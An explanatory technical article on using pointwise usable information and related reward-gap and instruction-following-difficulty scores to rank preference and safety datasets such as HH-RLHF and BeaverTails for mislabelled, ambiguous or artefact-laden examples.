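# Pointwise usable information as a tool for auditing alignment training data

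## Preference and safety data, and what can be wrong with an example

A large language model first learns to continue text, which alone does not make it helpful or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add those traits in later training, called alignment. Much of that training uses examples labelled with a judgement, such as which of two responses is better or whether an answer is safe. Paid annotators or other language models make these judgements, some of which are wrong.

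Pointwise usable information (PVI) measures, in bits, how much seeing the input of a single labelled example helps a given kind of model predict the recorded label. Researchers devised it for text classification and don't yet know whether it can also find bad examples in alignment data. Nobody appears to have published PVI scores for a whole preference dataset, so most of the evidence comes from mathematically similar scores.

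### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response somebody preferred (the chosen one) over the other (the rejected one). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, one of the best-known public sets of such pairs. Crowdworkers hired through online task markets held open-ended text conversations with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a second task, red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so anyone training a harmless assistant has to favour the reply they did not pick. Workers could also indicate how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the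 rest equally.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that when five annotators vote on a pair, the usual methods treat a 3-to-2 split exactly like a 5-to-0 one.

Most of those methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and sets

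P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, which the logistic function σ turns into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. As Wang, Dong and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2* (2024), adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt does not change these probabilities, so we can use rewards to compare responses to the same prompt but not to rank responses across prompts.

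A reward model is a language model that outputs this number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, using a loss of −log σ(reward gap) for each pair. Developers then use it to score responses automatically, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It keeps the same loss but replaces *r*(*x*, *y*) with β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)], which measures how much more probable the response is under the model in training (π) than under a frozen copy of the starting model (π_ref), scaled by a constant β. Under both methods, each pair pulls the model towards the response the label favours, and the loss does not distinguish careful labels from mistaken ones.

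### Safety labels

Comparing two responses doesn't show whether both are dangerous, so safety datasets also label single exchanges. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators check each question and answer in *BeaverTails* against 14 categories of harm, such as self-harm, privacy violation and financial crime. The annotators labeled an exchange "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. Otherwise they labeled it unsafe and recorded which categories it fell under. The label covers the question and answer together, so an exchange that begins with a question about committing a crime can be safe if the answer steers the user away from the crime.

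*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group at Peking University, extended the list to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. In one example, a user asks for help bribing an official without leaving evidence. A response that proposes using an intermediary is labeled unsafe, with moderate harm and three categories, including economic crime. A response that warns of the consequences and recommends an attorney is labeled safe.

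Both projects also collected preference pairs, with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, because the more helpful response can also be the more harmful one. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, about stealing files from a government database, both responses are unsafe, and the annotators ranked one as more helpful and the other as less harmful. BeaverTails required annotators to rank every safe response above every unsafe one on harmlessness, so a wrong safety label could also make the harmlessness ranking wrong unless an annotator noticed and flagged it.

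### Five datasets and how far their annotators agree

Five public datasets recur in research on this problem. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) uses all of them except BeaverTails to compare methods of cleaning preference data. The datasets differ a good deal in who labelled them.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic vetted its crowdworkers on the quality of their writing and did not filter them by whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. BeaverTails used more than 70 college-educated crowdworkers and collected about three labels per exchange. PKU-SafeRLHF used 28 full-time annotators, who considered a recommended label and an analysis from OpenAI's GPT-4. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes its labels from GPT-4 alone, which scored four responses to each instruction for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pairs are derived from those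 scores. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, with at least three rating each response. Comparing the ratings of the two responses to a prompt turns them into a pair.

| Dataset | Preference pairs | Reported agreement | Between whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 162,000 | 63% | crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers | Bai and colleagues |
| BeaverTails | 361,903 | 62% on helpfulness, 61% on harmlessness, 82% on safe or unsafe | crowdworkers | Ji and colleagues (2023) |
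| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 | 82% | crowdworkers and GPT-4 | Ji and colleagues (2024) |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 60% | GPT-4 and individual human judges | Cui and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | κ = 0.79 on helpfulness | annotators, after filtering | Wang and colleagues |

These figures are hard to compare because the annotation procedures differed. When a judge must pick one of two responses, guessing produces 50% agreement, so 61% to 63% is low. Bai and colleagues call their figure poor, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% and 76% for two earlier projects. The UltraFeedback judges could also declare a tie, which lowers chance agreement to 33%. On the 400 pairs in that test, the human judges agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4 agreed with each of them. The PKU-SafeRLHF figure may be partly due to annotators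 seeing GPT-4's recommendation.

HelpSteer2 measures agreement between annotators with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping only the three annotations closest to each other raised κ from 0.465 to 0.706. Dropping the samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. Wang and colleagues discarded about half of all annotations in the process. The gain therefore reflects both better labelling and the mere removal of disagreement, and κ doesn't show how much each contributed.

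In BeaverTails, annotators from the same workforce agreed 82% of the time on whether an exchange was safe but only 61% of the time on which of two responses was less harmful. An auditor can probably expect annotators to disagree more about preference pairs than about safety labels, even within one dataset.

### Mislabelled, ambiguous, artefact-laden

A *mislabelled* example has a recorded label that its annotators would withdraw on reflection. For example, a user asks how many miles there are in five kilometres, and the annotator chooses a response that says 8 over one that says 3.1 because she multiplied where she should have divided. She would change the label if she were shown the calculation. Yeh and Li use a stronger definition, which requires the rejected response to be "genuinely preferable". This definition assumes that there is a fact about which response is better in every pair.

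An *ambiguous* example may have no correct label, because careful annotators reasonably disagree about it. Suppose a user wants a toast for a retiring colleague, and one response is short and funny while the other is long and warm. An annotator could defend choosing either response.

An *artefact* is a surface feature that predicts the label because of how the data was produced, but is unrelated to the property the label is supposed to record. For example, most chosen responses in a dataset might come from a newer model that ends with an offer of further help, and most rejected ones from an older model that never does. If the newer model gives better instructions for boiling an egg, the label on that pair is correct, but a reward model can still predict it from the closing offer without using the instructions.

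Real cases are less clear-cut. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-read a sample of HH-RLHF. In their example of a plain mistake, a user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for other recommendations. The chosen response keeps talking about board games in general and offers to invent one, while the rejected response suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. Yeh and colleagues concede that even in this case the user might have meant other *board games*, though the chosen response doesn't name any of those either.

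Among the pairs on which their annotators disagreed most, they attributed only 2% to mislabelling, compared with 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. Fresh readers tend to agree about plain mistakes, so few mislabelled pairs would land in a low-agreement subset, and the 2% is not an estimate of the error rate of HH-RLHF as a whole.

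In some pairs, neither response is good. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both responses helped with a burglary, or both missed the point of a joke. The original annotators had no way to record that both were bad, so they had to pick one more or less at random. Such pairs count as ambiguous here, although the ambiguity is due more to the responses than to anyone's taste.

Annotators' preferences can also depend on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares rating each response separately with ranking the two side by side, and finds that the two formats can yield contradictory preferences for about 60% of the data. Ties are common in both formats (humans called 31% of pairs equal when ranking and 41% when rating), so some of the contradictions may be just a tie in one format and a narrow win in the other.

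Several studies have documented artefacts in preference data. Length is the one most often suspected, and Wang and colleagues warn that reward models trained on binary choices sometimes score length as if it were quality. In HelpSteer2 itself, the correlation between length and helpfulness is weak, at 0.08. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive responses sounded and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Such a pair can have two defects at once, since a worker who clicked the link might withdraw the label, and the mere presence of a link helps a model predict that label.

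### Why an audit needs a ranking

Reading all 361,903 helpfulness comparisons in BeaverTails once, at a minute per pair, would take one person about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. A single reading would also leave many labels in doubt, because two readers agree only 62% of the time.

Developers check samples instead. The PKU-SafeRLHF team brought in GPT-4 because human inspection had become the main bottleneck. GPT-4 checked 20% of the labelled data and sent back any batch with a pass rate below 80%. Human inspectors then sampled 10% and required a pass rate of 85%, and researchers made a final random check to the same standard. Sampling estimates how many labels in a batch are bad but doesn't identify the bad labels outside the sample, and a batch can pass with about one disputed label in seven.

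An audit score should rank the dataset so that bad examples are concentrated near the top, where reviewers start reading. Suppose 5% of 100,000 pairs are bad and a team has time to read 5,000. A random sample of that size would contain about 250 bad pairs. If the 5,000 pairs that a score ranks as most suspicious contain 2,000 bad ones, the score is worth computing, even though the other 3,000 are fine.

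Reviewers decide what to do with each pair, depending on the defect. They can flip the label of a mislabelled pair or drop the pair. An ambiguous pair may be worth keeping, perhaps with its split vote attached, and some researchers consider such variation in human labels useful information. To correct for an artefact, reviewers need new examples in which the feature does not predict the label. Pairs with artefacts may also be very easy for a model to predict, which would put them at the opposite end of the ranking from mislabelled pairs.

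### Surprise, entropy and bits

Difficulty scores such as PVI, the reward gap and the data map (a plot of examples by a model's confidence during training) mostly start from the probability a model gives the recorded label. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of that probability. The negative base-2 logarithm measures surprise in bits.

If a forecaster gives a coin a 1/2 probability of landing heads and it does, the surprise is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the surprise is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, so the bent coin's entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

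The same applies to votes on a preference pair. A 5-to-0 vote has an entropy of 0 bits, a 4-to-1 vote 0.72, and a 3-to-2 vote 0.97, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. Huang and colleagues weight each annotator by estimated reliability and then use this entropy to measure how contested a pair is. Reward gaps can also be converted to bits with the Bradley-Terry formula. The recorded label has a surprisal of 0.18 bits under the reward model when the gap is 2, and 3.07 bits when it is −2.

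Low surprise is informative only on held-out data, the examples that researchers keep out of training. Bai and colleagues held out 5% in their standard split. A model can memorise the labels of its training examples without getting any better at predicting the labels of new ones. This is a particular problem in an audit, because a model that has memorised a wrong label gives it a high probability, so the error looks like an easy, correctly labelled example.

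## How usable information is computed for a single example

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute. Its motivating example is an army that encrypts its messages and an opponent who intercepts them and tries to predict from each one whether an attack is coming. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the mutual information between the messages and the army's plans is the number of bits by which reading the messages lowers the entropy of the plans. Encryption doesn't change this number, because a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the original text. But a real reader may learn nothing from the encrypted messages.

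### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues represent the reader as a set of predictors V, the model family. In a preference audit, V might contain every reward model that fine-tuning can produce from one pretrained network. Each predictor *f* takes either an input *x* or the null input ∅, which carries no information, and returns a probability for every possible label. Write *f*[*x*](*y*) for the probability that *f* gives to label *y* after seeing *x*. The definitions, in bits, are:

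- **Predictive V-entropy:** H_V(Y) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[∅](Y)]
- **Conditional V-entropy:** H_V(Y|X) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[X](Y)]
- **V-information, or usable information:** I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

E is the average over the data distribution, and "inf" is the lowest average that predictors in V can reach or approach. So H_V(Y) is the average surprise of the best predictor without the input, and H_V(Y|X) is the average surprise of the best predictor given the input. Suppose attacks follow half of the messages, so the best predictor without the input has an average surprise of 1 bit. If the best predictor in V has an average surprise of 0.3 bits given the plain text, the plain text contains 0.7 bits of usable information. The encrypted text contains no usable information if no predictor in V can get below 1 bit with it.

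When V contains every possible function, these quantities equal Shannon's. With a narrower V, they can leave out information that is present in the input. For example, if V contains only linear predictors, a highly nonlinear encoding of the label may be almost useless (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026). The direction of the arrow in I_V(X → Y) matters because predicting Y from X can be easy when predicting X from Y is hard. Modern cryptography, for example, relies on functions that are quick to compute and slow to reverse.

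V must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some predictor in V can output a given distribution over the labels, V must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. Without this condition, seeing the input could make the best available prediction worse. For example, suppose a reader must give an attack a 90% chance if a message has more than three exclamation marks and a 10% chance otherwise. If exclamation marks have nothing to do with attacks, this reader does worse than someone who always says 50%, and the usable information is negative. A reader who may ignore the message can say 50% instead. With optional ignorance, usable information is never below zero, and it is exactly zero when input and label are independent. Most neural networks meet the condition, because training can set the weights on the input to zero.

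Processing an input, for example by decrypting it, can increase its usable information about the label, even though it cannot increase the Shannon information (the data processing inequality). In the question about how many miles there are in five kilometres, writing out the calculation under the prompt adds nothing that a reader couldn't derive from the prompt, but a small model may predict the preference label much better when given the calculation. Xu and colleagues argue that this is a reason to prefer their measure in machine learning, since a neural network is useful largely because it turns raw input into features that make prediction easier. An auditor also has to fix the format of the input as well as the model, because a new prompt template or a summary of a long conversation could change every score.

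### Two fine-tuned models and a subtraction

Usable information is an average over a whole dataset, whereas an auditor needs a number for each example. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, supplied one by defining pointwise usable information:

PVI(*x* → *y*) = −log₂ *g*[∅](*y*) + log₂ *g′*[*x*](*y*)

Here *g* is the best predictor in V without the input and *g′* the best predictor with it. Nobody can find the exact best predictors, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate them by fine-tuning:

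1. Split the labelled data into a training set and a held-out set drawn from the same distribution.
2. Fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on the training inputs and their labels. This is *g′*.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on the same labels, with an empty string in place of every input. This is *g*, which can learn only how common each label is.
4. For each held-out example, take the log-probability that *g′* gives the recorded label and subtract the log-probability that *g* gives it.

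The mean of these scores over the held-out set is the estimate of usable information. The procedure takes two fine-tuning runs and one pass over the held-out data. If the labels come from a short, fixed list, an auditor could skip the second run and instead count how often each label occurs in the training set.

If two labels are equally common and *g′* gives the recorded one a probability of 0.8, the PVI is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. If *g′* gives it 0.2, the PVI is −1.32 bits. A negative score means that *g′*, which uses the input, gives the recorded label a lower probability than *g* does from the label frequencies alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention mislabelling as one of many possible reasons. The model can still predict the recorded label when the score is negative. If 90% of labels are "safe" and *g′* gives that label a probability of 0.8 on a safe example, the PVI is −0.17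 bits, although *g′* still predicts "safe".

PVI depends on the distribution as well as the example. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!", labelled positive, could come from restaurant reviews or film reviews, and they would expect its PVI to differ between the two. A preference pair's PVI could likewise change when a developer merges its dataset with another. An auditor can compare the mean PVI of two annotators' labels, but neither mean is the usable information in that annotator's data, because the models were fitted to everyone's data. If a subset had only one label, for example, the usable information measured with models fitted to that subset alone would be zero, since the label is certain without the input.

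### How much data the estimate needs

A finite dataset gives only an estimate of usable information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Suppose that every log-probability, in natural units, lies between −B and B. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N examples is off by no more than

4 × (Rademacher complexity of V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of predictors V can fit pure noise. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. A richer V can fit noise better, so it needs more data.

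The second term alone can be large for a small preference dataset. With δ = 0.05 and B = 5, which rules out probabilities below about 0.7%, the term is 0.34 bits for HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs, while a balanced two-way label has only 1 bit to predict. For the 361,903 pairs in BeaverTails, it falls to 0.06 bits. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors are probably much smaller, but it applies only to the dataset average and doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any single example's score.

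Ethayarajh and colleagues use a more practical check. They trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on growing fractions of SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. On average, training on 80% of the data gave the same estimate as training on all of it, which suggests that the dataset was large enough not to distort the result. An auditor could repeat this check on a preference dataset. If the estimate were still rising at the full size, many pairs would look harder than they are because the model had not been trained on enough similar examples.

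### Overfitting shows up in bits first

Training a model for too long on the same examples can distort PVI well before accuracy suffers. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, whereas PVI depends on the probability of the correct label. If *g′* lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.60, its prediction is still right, but the example's PVI falls by 0.66 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw this when they trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. By the tenth epoch, the estimate of usable information on the test set was at its lowest for all four models, while test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak.

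Reward models seem especially prone to overfitting. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained reward models of three sizes on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF, with labels generated by a larger reward model, and found that they began to overfit after one or two epochs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, but validation loss and accuracy were best after the first. The technical report on Cohere's language model *Command A* (2025) describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls training for one epoch common practice but lists several projects that got strong results with two or more.

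Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to rare comparisons. When two responses are compared only once, the loss −log σ(reward gap) keeps falling as the gap grows, so unlimited training drives the gap towards infinity in favour of whichever response was labelled better. In their example, the true rewards are 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse one. A label drawn from the Bradley-Terry model favours the worse response 27% of the time, and the fitted model then becomes infinitely confident in the wrong answer. Most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one or a few pairs, so an auditor should stop training when held-out loss is lowest, even if accuracy has not yet fallen.

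### Scoring the data that trained the model

An auditor usually wants to find bad examples in the training set itself, where memorisation can hide them by raising their PVI. For example, a wrong preference label has a PVI of −3.32 bits if *g′* was not trained on it and gives it a probability of 0.05, but 0.97 bits if *g′* has memorised it and gives it a probability of 0.98.

Cross-fitting ensures that each example is scored by a model that never trained on it. The auditor divides the dataset into folds, trains a model on all but one, scores the fold that was left out, and repeats this until every fold has been scored. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set the same requirement for the probabilities in their widely used method for finding label errors, and suggest computing them by cross-validation, which rotates the folds in the same way. Using ten folds instead of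 two lets each model train on 90% of the data rather than half, but requires ten fine-tuning runs instead of two. All pairs that share a prompt should go into the same fold, because otherwise a model could train on a response that it later scores.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, did this with real preference data, including a version of UltraFeedback. They split the data randomly in half, trained one model on each half with DPO, and used each model to score the half it had not seen. They ran this procedure three times, training six models in all, and averaged each pair's three scores.

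Other reward-gap studies do not hold out the examples they score. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the data each time, and then scored the same training pairs. About 25% of the pairs had a negative average gap. Memorisation raises the gaps, so models that had not seen the pairs would probably have given a larger share of them negative gaps. Yeh and Li take the same approach in their benchmark, using eight reward models trained on the dataset they clean.

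Cross-fitting guards against memorising individual labels but not against mistakes that follow a pattern. If annotators consistently prefer replies with broken web links, a model can learn this preference from the other folds and predict the same mistake in the fold it scores.

### From reward gap to PVI

For a preference pair, the input is a prompt with two responses, A and B, and the label is the one the annotator preferred. The responses are in random order, so the preferred one is A half of the time.

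The null model sees neither the prompt nor the responses. The best it can do is give each label a probability of one half, so −log₂ *g*[∅](*y*) = 1. The other model is a Bradley-Terry reward model, which gives the recorded label a probability of σ(reward gap). Substituting both into the definition gives

PVI = 1 + log₂ σ(reward gap)

The random order of the responses matters because public datasets often store the chosen response first. A null model trained on such data would learn that the first response is always the chosen one and give it a probability near 1, so no pair could have a PVI much above zero.

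A Bradley-Terry model doesn't fully satisfy optional ignorance, since it cannot give the first response a 70% chance of being preferred regardless of what the two responses are. But when the responses are in random order, the best constant prediction is 50%, which a reward model can produce by giving every response the same reward, so usable information still cannot fall below zero.

In the table, the gaps of 3, 0 and −3 are illustrative. The other gaps are for three example pairs from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, averaged over their ten reward models.

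| Pair | Reward gap | Probability of the recorded label | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a singer's home address, refusal chosen | 9.16 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
| Illustration | 3 | 0.953 | 0.93 |
| Request for a running routine, answered with two similar questions | 0.0027 | 0.501 | 0.00 |
| Illustration | 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| Illustration | −3 | 0.047 | −3.40 |
| Question about how to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.003 | −7.46 |

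A pair can score at most 1 bit, because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove, but its score has no lower limit. Once the gap is well below zero, each further unit of decrease lowers the score by about 1.44 bits. A few pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the recorded label can therefore cancel out the positive scores of many pairs that it predicts well.

PVI always rises with the reward gap, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the gap from the same held-out model. An auditor who reads the 5,000 lowest-ranked pairs will read the same pairs with either measure. For preference data, PVI adds units and a meaningful average, but ranking by it cannot reveal a bad pair that ranking by the reward gap would miss. Evidence about reward gaps is therefore directly relevant to PVI.

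The equivalence holds for a single model but can break when an auditor averages several. Suppose two models give one pair gaps of 4 and −2, and both give another pair a gap of 0.5. The first pair has a higher mean gap than the second (1 against 0.5) but a lower mean PVI (−0.55 bits against 0.32), because PVI heavily penalises the one confident disagreement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues average gaps, while Gao and colleagues average the loss −ln σ(gap), with the gap computed from DPO's log-probability ratios. Dividing that average by ln 2 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the mean PVI, so their scores are PVI scores in different units, although they don't present them that way.

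### The ceiling that noisy labels impose

Even a perfect model can extract only so much information from noisy labels. Suppose that every pair has a better response and that each recorded label picks it out with a probability of 0.75, independently of everything else. The ideal predictor knows which response is better but not whether the annotator slipped on this occasion, so it gives the better response a probability of 0.75. Its average surprise is

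−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

Usable information therefore cannot exceed 1 − 0.81, or about 0.19 bits. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a set of predictors never raises its conditional entropy, so no real model family can beat this ideal predictor. The ideal predictor gives every correct label a score of 0.58 bits and every wrong label a score of −1. Its reward gap is 1.10 in size for every pair, so a reward model that gives gaps of 3 or 4 on such data is overconfident.

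These assumptions may roughly fit HH-RLHF. Two annotators who are each independently right 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on 63%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. By the same reasoning, those labellers are right about 84% of the time, which raises the ceiling to 0.36 bits.

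But agreement alone does not determine the ceiling, because noise is rarely spread evenly across pairs. Suppose annotators always agree on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would still agree 63% of the time overall, but the ceiling would be 0.26 bits, compared with 0.20 for evenly spread noise. A low estimate of usable information therefore has at least two possible explanations, a weak model and noisy labels, and an auditor cannot tell which applies from the estimate alone. If the estimate for a preference dataset is 0.15 bits, the model might already capture most of what anyone could predict.

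### One threshold does not suit both safety classes

Randomising the order of responses balances the labels of preference pairs, but safety labels can't be balanced this way. If 10% of the exchanges in a dataset are unsafe, the null model learns that frequency, and its surprisal is −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits for an "unsafe" label and −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits for a "safe" one. These are also the highest PVI scores that the two classes can reach, because *g′* can give the recorded label a probability of at most 1.

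In three text-classification datasets, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions started to go wrong when PVI fell to about 0.5 bits. In this safety dataset, a cut-off of 0.5 bits would flag every safe example, even those the model classifies with complete certainty.

Zero is no better as a cut-off. An example labelled "safe" has a negative score whenever *g′* gives that label a probability below 0.9, whereas one labelled "unsafe" has a negative score only when the probability is below 0.1. If *g′* gives "safe" a probability of 0.85 for an exchange labelled "unsafe", the example still scores log₂(0.15/0.10), or +0.58 bits.

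The imbalance also affects the bottom of the ranking, where reviewers start. If *g′* gives a recorded label a probability of 0.05, the PVI is −4.17 bits for a "safe" label and −1 bit for an "unsafe" one. Reviewers will therefore see suspected dangers labelled "safe" long before harmless exchanges labelled "unsafe". This order may suit a developer who worries mainly about missed dangers, but one investigating why an assistant refuses innocent requests will need to rank the two classes separately.

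Northcutt and colleagues deal with the problem by setting a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives the class across examples with that label. Their method flags an example as a likely error when its probability for a *different* class reaches that class's threshold. If examples labelled "unsafe" receive an average probability of 0.6 for "unsafe", the method flags an exchange labelled "safe" once the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 or more. If the average for "safe" is 0.95, it flags an exchange labelled "unsafe" only when the probability of "safe" reaches 0.95. The thresholds therefore adjust for a class on which the model tends to be overconfident, which subtracting the null model's log-probability does not do.

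### Instruction-following difficulty

A related score uses only one response and needs no preference label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD) to select examples for teaching a model to follow instructions. They wanted to know how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. In its now common form, the score is

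IFD(*x*, *y*) = perplexity of *y* given *x* / perplexity of *y* alone

Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise per token in bits, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Taking logarithms for a response of N tokens gives

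−log₂ IFD(*x*, *y*) = (1/N) × [log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*) − log₂ *p*(*y*)]

The expression in square brackets has the same form as PVI, with the prompt as the input and the whole response as the label. Suppose a 50-token response has a perplexity of 12 alone and 8 after its prompt. Its IFD is 0.67, so the prompt contributes 0.58 bits per token, or about 29 bits in total. If the prompt makes the response less predictable, the IFD is above 1 and the PVI is negative.

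Li and colleagues originally divided the average losses rather than the perplexities. Their follow-up, *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses perplexities, as do Yeh and Li and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026). *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training examples for writing code in the hardware language Verilog, still uses losses and discards examples that score 1 or more. The same examples score above 1 with either ratio, but the two ratios can rank examples differently on each side of 1. The response above has a loss ratio of 0.84. A more predictable response, whose perplexity falls from 2.5 to 2, has a loss ratio of 0.76 and a perplexity ratio of 0.80, so it ranks as easier than the first response by loss but harder by perplexity.

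IFD differs from PVI in several ways, chiefly in having no null model. PVI compares two fine-tuned models, one that predicts the output from the input and one that predicts it without the input. IFD uses one model for both terms. Li and colleagues used a model briefly trained on about 1,000 instructions with their answers, and *Superfiltering* used the small language model GPT-2 with no further training. Neither had learned to predict this dataset's responses without their prompts. A fine-tuned null model could learn, for example, that most responses open with the same polite phrase, and so assign that phrase a higher probability. IFD may therefore attribute to the prompt an improvement in prediction that a null model could achieve from patterns common across the responses, and its average does not estimate usable information as Xu and colleagues define it.

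Averaging per token also changes the ranking. A prompt might contribute 20 bits to an answer of 10 tokens and 40 bits to an answer of 400 tokens. PVI would be higher for the long answer, but the short one counts as much easier under IFD. Earlier tokens in a long answer often make later ones predictable, so the prompt probably contributes less per token as answers get longer. A high IFD may therefore partly reflect length.

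People also use the two scores for different purposes. An auditor looking for errors would start with the examples that have the lowest PVI. Li and colleagues discard examples with an IFD above 1 because they consider the prompt and response mismatched. Of the rest, they keep those with the highest IFD, which they regard as the most instructive. In PVI terms, these are examples with small positive scores.

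A low IFD also doesn't show that a response is good. For example, a detailed answer to a request for help with a burglary may be easy to predict from the request. Yeh and Li adapt the score to preference pairs by subtracting the rejected response's IFD from the chosen one's, and treat the pairs with the smallest differences as suspect. This difference compares how much the prompt helps predict each response. Calculating it doesn't involve training a model on annotators' preferences, so it can rank pairs quite differently from the PVI of the preference label.

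## The case that low scores mark wrong labels

A model trained on thousands of labelled examples learns whatever pattern predicts most of the labels. If annotators usually label correctly, that pattern is roughly the rule they were following. When the model gives a held-out label a low probability, either the model or the annotator has misapplied the rule. The better the model, the more likely it is that the annotator made the mistake.

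Suppose that 5% of binary labels are wrong, and that a model picks the correct label 90% of the time, with mistakes independent of the annotators'. The model disagrees with the recorded label on 14% of examples, made up of 4.5% where the annotator is wrong and 9.5% where the model is wrong. About a third of the disagreements are therefore label errors, compared with 5% of labels overall. If the model is right 98% of the time, the share rises to 72%. An auditor who starts with the strongest disagreements should find an even higher share of label errors.

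Low scores are weaker evidence of wrong labels in preference data. If 20% of labels are wrong and the reward model is right about 70% of pairs, label errors make up 37% of the pairs where the model and the label disagree, which is less than twice their share of the dataset.

### What the argument assumes

For low scores to mark wrong labels, the correct label must be more common than any other among similar examples. With two labels, this means an error rate below 50%, since above that the model learns the reverse of the rule. With many labels, most can be wrong if the errors are spread widely enough across the alternatives. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) cites a finding that neural networks still performed well when random labels outnumbered the original ones 100 to 1.

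The errors must also not be systematic. If annotators make the same mistake whenever an example has a certain feature, the model can learn the mistake as part of the rule. And the model must not have memorised the labels it scores, which cross-fitting ensures.

An auditor has to make some assumption of this kind. *Label Errors*, a set of MIT lecture slides, explains that a model's probabilities reflect both its own errors and the noise in the labels, and that separating the two requires an assumption about how the noise arises. Confident learning, the method of Northcutt and colleagues, assumes that the chance of a mistake depends on the classes involved and not on the individual example. An annotator might label safe exchanges "unsafe" more often than the reverse, but would be as likely to mislabel an easy exchange as a hard one of the same class.

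### PVI on grammar and inference data

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that PVI can find mislabelled examples. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI, on MultiNLI (the same task with more varied texts) and on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. On held-out data, mean PVI was higher for examples the model predicted correctly than for those it got wrong, by 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA.

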